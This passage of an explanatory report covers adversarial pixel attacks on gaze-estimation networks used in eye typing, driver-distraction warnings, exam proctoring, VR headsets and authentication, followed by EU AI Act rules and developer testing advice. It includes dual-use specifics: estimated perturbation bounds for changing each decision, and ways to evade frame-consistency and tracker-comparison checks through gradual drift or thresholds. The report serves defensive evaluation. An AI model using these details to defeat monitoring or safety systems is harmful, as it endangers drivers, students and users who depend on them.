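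Checking consistency between frames is harder for gaze than for most moving objects, because the eyes naturally jump. A 20° movement takes less than a tenth of a second, or two to three frames at 30 frames a second, so a sudden change does not prove an attack. An attacker could also avoid sudden changes by shifting the prediction half a degree per frame, which would reach 15° within a second. Such a check would mainly catch attacks that work in some frames and fail in others.

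A geometric tracker provides a more independent check, because an attack on the network's input crop does not alter the tracker's separate infrared image. Even if both systems used the same altered frame, changes of 4 grey levels could imitate only about 0.1° to 0.4° of eye rotation. This assumes that the tracker finds the pupil from its visible edge. If it uses another neural network instead, an attacker may be able to fool that network too.

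The comparison still needs a threshold. An appearance-based estimator with an ordinary error of 4° will often differ from an accurate tracker by that much, so an alarm set at 4° would often go off without an attack. With a threshold of 12°, an attacker could shift the estimated point of gaze by about 13 cm at a distance of 60 cm without triggering the alarm. A developer who can rely on a geometric tracker also has less reason to use a webcam estimator.

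## What do the results mean for eye tracking, driver monitoring and authentication?

How much a gaze error matters depends on how the application uses the estimate. A shift of 1.5° can make a gaze keyboard select the wrong letter, but a car that follows EU rules would have to misjudge an attentive driver's gaze by about 30° before it gave a false distraction warning. The attacks of Xu and colleagues produced shifts of both sizes. However, the attacker needs access to the images, and someone with that access can often do the same damage more simply. No published study appears to have shown a pixel attack causing a wrong keystroke, a missing warning or a false login.

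### From degrees to centimetres

If a user at distance $D$ faces a screen squarely and looks at a point $\phi$ degrees to one side, an outward shift of $\theta$ degrees moves the estimated point of gaze by

$$d = D\,[\tan(\phi+\theta)-\tan\phi].$$

For someone looking straight at the screen, $\phi$ is zero and the distances are:

| Shift in gaze direction | Phone at 30 cm | Laptop at 60 cm | Wall display at 2 m |
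|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.5 cm | 1.0 cm | 3.5 cm |
| 5° | 2.6 cm | 5.2 cm | 17 cm |
| 10° | 5.3 cm | 10.6 cm | 35 cm |
| 20° | 11 cm | 22 cm | 73 cm |
| 60° | 52 cm | 104 cm | 3.5 m |

A 14-inch laptop screen is about 31 cm wide, so it spans 29° when viewed from 60 cm. Any sideways shift larger than that puts the estimate off the screen, wherever the user was looking. An application could therefore easily reject the 60° shifts in the 2021 experiments. Shifts of 2° to 25° that end on the screen would be more useful to an attacker, but Xu and colleagues did not try any targets in that range.

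### Typing by eye

A keyboard with ten columns across that laptop screen has keys about 3 cm wide, so a user looking at the centre of a key is only 1.5° from the next one. An uncalibrated webcam estimator is typically off by 3° to 5°, which is too inaccurate for such keys even without an attack. A practical keyboard therefore needs larger keys or personal calibration. Using five columns increases the margin to about 3°, but even Gaze-Net's prediction moved by about that much when each pixel changed by one grey level.

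An attacker might want to change what someone types with an eye tracker, or to stop a person who cannot use their hands from communicating. Either attack would require altering the camera frames before the gaze estimator receives them, and malicious software with that access could usually insert keystrokes directly. Adversarial images are more useful when the video is sent to a separate device or a cloud service and the attacker can access the video but not the keyboard software.

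Gaze keyboards usually select a key only after the user's gaze has rested on it for a set time. If that time is half a second and the camera records 30 frames a second, an attacker has to hold the estimate on the wrong key for 15 frames in a row. Preventing the user from typing is easier, because an estimate that keeps jumping between keys never rests long enough to select one. The user can see a wrong letter and easily delete it, but a gaze-controlled wheelchair may move before its user notices the error.

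### Driver monitoring

All new cars and vans in the EU have had to include a distraction warning system since 7 July 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 183, which is modelled on the EU rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' page on *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

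The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the technical requirements. The monitored area begins 30° below the driver's eye level and by default excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10° margin around them. The car must warn a driver whose gaze stays in this area for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. At 50 km/h, a car travels 49 m in 3.5 seconds. The limits can be 1.5 seconds longer in difficult conditions that the manufacturer has documented.

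An attack would have to raise the estimated gaze by at least 15° to hide a driver's look at a phone 45° below eye level. To cause a false warning while the driver looks straight ahead, it would have to lower the estimate by 30° and keep it there for 3.5 seconds, or about 105 frames. A very short glance out of the area and back does not restart the count. The manufacturer sets the time limit for such a glance, which must be at least 50 milliseconds, so an attack that worked only in scattered frames would not suppress the warning.

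A private driver has little reason to attack the system, because the same rules require a way to switch off the warning or the whole system by hand until the car next starts. A professional driver whose employer records distraction has more to gain, as does someone who wants to annoy or distract another driver. Both would need either access to the camera's data inside the vehicle or a physical attack, which nobody has demonstrated on a gaze-based driver monitor. Covering the camera would trigger a failure warning, which the system must show when its sensor receives no light.

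In the official test, at least one driver looks at points such as their lap, the glove box and the infotainment display, once at low speed and once at higher speed. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no beard. The manufacturer must also document repeated tests with a representative group of drivers. Neither procedure includes adversarial images, so a car could pass even if its network is as easy to mislead as Full-Face.

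We don't know whether production driver-monitoring systems are that easy to mislead. They have to work at night, so they usually use infrared cameras, while Xu and colleagues attacked networks that take visible-light images. The laptop data used for three of their four networks also contains no gaze more than 20° below the horizontal. A car's network has to handle much lower gaze directions, which could make it more or less vulnerable to attack.

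### Monitoring exams

Software that supervises online exams can flag a student who keeps looking away from the screen. The student is also the likely attacker, and often owns the camera and computer. If the gaze network runs on that computer, a skilled student may be able to extract its weights.

At 60 cm, the side of the laptop screen is 14.5° from its centre. Notes lying 20° to the side are about 6° beyond the edge, so a 4° estimation error will often make it unclear whether the student is looking at them or at the screen, even without an attack. For notes 40° to the side, an attack would have to shift the estimate by about 25° to place it on the screen. A small perturbation also doesn't hide other faces, voices or open programs, which the software may check for, or prevent an examiner who reviews the recording from seeing where the student's eyes point.

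The opposite attack would make an honest student appear to look away. The attacker would need access to that student's video, but the attack could do more harm, particularly if an institution treats the software's flag as proof. Ordinary errors can also cause false accusations, so human review of the recording is worthwhile in either case.

### How strong would the attack have to be?

The published error curves give a rough idea of the perturbation bound that each decision would require. The estimates below take a starting distance of 60° from the target and use the averages that Xu and colleagues measured with their smallest steps:

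| Change in the decision | Shift needed | Bound for Full-Face | Bound for Gaze-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the neighbouring 3 cm key | 1.5° | 1 or less | 1 or less |
| Hide a look at notes 20° to the side | about 6° | 1 or less | 2 to 4 |
| Hide a look 45° down into the lap | 15° | 1 or less | 4 to 8 |
| Cause a false warning for an attentive driver | 30° | 1 to 2 | 8 to 16 |

These figures assume full access to the weights and direct control of the pixels. They come from one person's pictures and from attacks aimed at distant corner targets, so the bound for a sideways or upward shift could be different. They also leave out the estimator's ordinary error, which may already have moved the prediction part of the way. But they show that the 60° result is a poor measure of risk, because for three of the four decisions, Full-Face would need pixel changes of no more than one grey level.

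### Headsets and models that use gaze data

Virtual-reality headsets record the eyes in close-up with infrared cameras. They can use the gaze direction to select menu items or to render full detail only where the user is looking. If the detailed region extends 10° around the estimated gaze, shifting the estimate by more than 10° leaves the user looking at a blurred picture. An attacker would need access to the eye-camera images, but ordinary apps normally receive processed gaze data at most.

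Several studies have attacked software that receives this processed data. *Securing Virtual Reality Experiences* (Kundu, Denton and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on networks that detect cybersickness, the nausea, dizziness and eye strain that virtual reality can cause. In one of its two datasets, the inputs were gaze direction, pupil size and position, eye openness and head rotation from 27 people. The network rates the sickness as none, low, medium or high, and the headset responds by blurring or narrowing the view. The attacks altered the inputs so that the network gave the wrong rating and the headset did not respond.

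The strongest attack cut one network's accuracy on that dataset by a factor of 5.69. Even if accuracy started at 100%, it would have ended below 18%, which is worse than guessing if the four ratings are equally common. Kundu and colleagues also tested the attack on people riding a virtual roller coaster and report that it made the experience much worse. A separate detector recognised attacked inputs with 90% accuracy by looking for unusual patterns in how much each input contributed to the rating.

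*Adversarial VR* (Ahmed, Kundu and Hoque, 2025) presents an open-source testbed for the same problem. A headset streams eye-tracking and head-tracking data from a virtual maze to a detection network, and the software can alter the data on the way. The strongest attack reduced the accuracy of a Transformer network by a factor of 5.94.

*Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling*, by Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling, describes attacks on classifiers that identify whether someone is reading a comic, a newspaper or a textbook. The classifiers use 54 features, such as blink rate and the average length of eye movements, computed over 45 seconds. Altering the features reduced the accuracy of one classifier, a support vector machine, from 89% to 24%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The same altered features reduced the accuracy of another, a random forest, from 86% to 43%.

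These changes were not very small. On average, they moved a sample's features by 56% of the average distance between two unaltered samples (4.3 against 7.8). The attack also changed each feature separately, so some of the altered combinations may not match any movement an eye could make. In one defence, Hagestedt and colleagues retrained the classifier on attacked samples and half the original number of training samples, which raised the accuracy under attack to 56%. One targeted attack still fooled the retrained classifier every time, though with very large changes.

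None of these attacks altered an eye image, because the networks and classifiers under attack do not take images as input. To start from the pixels, an attacker would have to calculate how each pixel changes the gaze direction $\mathbf{g}$ and how that in turn changes the classifier's output $C$:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial \mathbf{x}} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \mathbf{g}}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{g}}{\partial \mathbf{x}}.$$

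An altered eye image changes only part of the cybersickness networks' input, because head rotation comes from motion sensors. Each prediction by Kundu and colleagues' networks also used 90 time steps, so the attacker would have to alter a whole series of images. The reading classifiers are even harder to attack. Their 45-second window contains 1,350 gaze points at 30 a second, and the software counts a fixation (a pause of the eye) only when at least three consecutive points lie close together. A tiny change in gaze usually leaves the number of fixations the same, so the gradient of that number is zero.

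### Four uses in authentication

Gaze can play several different roles in a login, and a wrong gaze direction has different effects in each.

| Use | Likely effect of a shifted gaze direction | Other checks in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Entering a code by gaze | Refusal | The secret code, a limit on attempts |
| Checking that the user is attending or live | Wrongful acceptance or refusal | Face or iris match, open eyelids, depth or infrared sensing |
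| Recognising a person by their eye movements | Mostly refusal | The other person's movement pattern, a second factor |
| Iris recognition | None directly | Iris match, liveness check |

When a user enters a code by looking at digits, a shifted gaze estimate selects the wrong ones. If each of four digits has a 30% chance of changing, the system registers the correct code only 24% of the time (0.7⁴). This doesn't help an intruder, who would still need to know the code. The realistic harm is that repeated failures lock out the rightful user.

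Attention checks carry the clearest risk of wrongful acceptance. A phone may require its owner to look at it before unlocking, so that nobody can unlock it by holding it in front of an owner who is looking elsewhere. If the phone accepts a gaze within 10° of the camera and the owner is looking 30° away, shifting the estimated gaze 20° toward the camera would pass the check. The face would still have to match, and a separate check for open eyes would still stop someone from unlocking the phone with a sleeping owner's face. Someone who is only holding the phone also cannot edit the camera image inside it.

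Some liveness checks ask the user to follow a moving dot, so an attacker would have to steer the gaze estimate to a new direction each time the dot moved. Others test whether recorded eye movements look natural. In *Swap It Like Its Hot*, Narkar and David-John (2024) fooled the second kind by digitally replacing the iris in each eye image with another person's. The gaze data from the altered images passed as real up to 58% of the time.

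This is the closest published work to a pixel attack on gaze authentication. It replaces the visible iris pattern and depends on the gaze data still looking natural, whereas the attacks of Xu and colleagues aim to make the gaze data wrong. Xu and colleagues mention authentication as a use of gaze estimation but do not attack an authentication system. No study appears to have used small pixel changes to make a complete gaze-based login accept the wrong person.

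Systems that recognise people by their eye movements use features such as the speed of each movement and the length of each pause. Adding the same 5° to every gaze direction would leave most of these features almost unchanged. A shift that varied between frames would distort them badly, since a jump of 1° between frames at 30 frames a second looks like a movement of 30° a second. The system would then usually refuse the user. To be accepted as someone else, an attacker would have to reproduce that person's pattern over many frames. Hagestedt and colleagues' targeted attacks suggest that this could work on a classifier whose input features the attacker can edit, but the classifiers they tested identified types of document rather than people.

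Iris recognition compares the fine texture of the iris and does not use gaze direction. However, if the system rejects pictures in which the eye seems to look away, a shifted gaze estimate could again cause it to refuse access. Perturbations can also target the iris recognition network, but that is a different attack with a different goal.

### What does EU law require?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers adversarial examples, but only for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the technical safeguards for these systems must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not set a perturbation bound or a maximum angular error. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies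 legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

The article does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in listed fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

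Of the uses discussed here, exam monitoring is the most clearly high-risk under the Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses, published online by the Future of Life Institute, includes AI that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests at educational and vocational institutions. From December 2027, providers of such software will therefore have to consider adversarial examples. The Commission was still working on detailed guidance in May 2026, when its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) included a section on this category.

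Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to distraction warnings in cars. The EU's vehicle safety regulation is in Section B of the Act's Annex I, a group of product laws to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists those articles, and Article 15 is not among them. Lawmakers could add similar requirements to the vehicle rules, but the current test procedure for distraction warnings has none. A separate system that an employer uses to monitor and evaluate its drivers could instead fall under the Act's employment category.

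Most gaze-based logins are probably outside the high-risk category. The Act's list of biometric uses exempts systems whose only purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be, and entering a code by gaze does not use biometric data to identify anyone.

Gaze keyboards and headset menus are also unlikely to qualify. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component, and its explanatory text says that systems intended solely for user assistance or convenience do not have a safety function. A gaze-controlled wheelchair is less clear, because the definition still covers components whose failure endangers people. Even if the gaze control counts as a safety component, the high-risk rules for products apply only if the safety law covering the wheelchair requires an outside body to assess it.

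### What should a developer test?

A developer can start by listing who might want a wrong result, what that person can access and which decision they would want to change. When testing exam-monitoring software, the developer should assume that the attacker controls the camera and may have the model's weights. In a car, it matters more who can access the camera's data and whether anything placed in the cabin could affect the gaze estimate.

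The tests should then measure changed decisions, because an average angular error can hide them. If $A$ is the application's decision and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i$ the attacked version of picture $\mathbf{x}_i$, the proportion of decisions that change at a bound ε is

$$F(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big\{A(\mathcal{G}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i))\neq A(\mathcal{G}(\mathbf{x}_i))\big\}.$$

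Targets should match the application, such as a neighbouring key or a direction just above the 30° line in a car. The bounds should start at 1, since even that may be enough, and the attack should use many steps and several random starts. Adding random noise at the same bounds would show how many decisions change without an attacker. For systems that average over time or wait for a gaze to rest, $\mathbf{x}_i$ should be a whole video sequence.

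In a test, the number of people matters more than the number of frames. If an attack fails on one sequence from each of 300 different people, it would probably succeed on fewer than 1% of similar people. Three hundred frames of one person would be very weak evidence about anyone else. The test group should include people with glasses, beards and different eye shapes, especially because the official car test leaves out glasses and beards by default.

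Developers who start from someone else's network should also check where it came from, since tests on ordinary images will not reveal a backdoor. Du and colleagues note that companies, research institutes and individuals share pre-trained gaze models on public platforms such as GitHub. Developers can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by recording the model's source and training data and checking that the file has not changed since release.

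If the application passes gaze data to another model, that model needs its own test. Hagestedt and colleagues recommend such tests before anyone relies on a classifier's output. They generated an attacked sample in only 0.05 seconds on a laptop. The test should include both freely altered features and errors that the gaze estimator could produce, such as a constant shift or sudden jumps.

Finally, the developer has to decide what happens when the estimate looks unreliable. A keyboard can require confirmation before it sends a message, a login can fall back to a password, and exam-monitoring software can send the recording to a human reviewer without logging a violation. A wheelchair should stop, but stopping can be dangerous on a road crossing, so its user needs a second control that does not depend on the camera.
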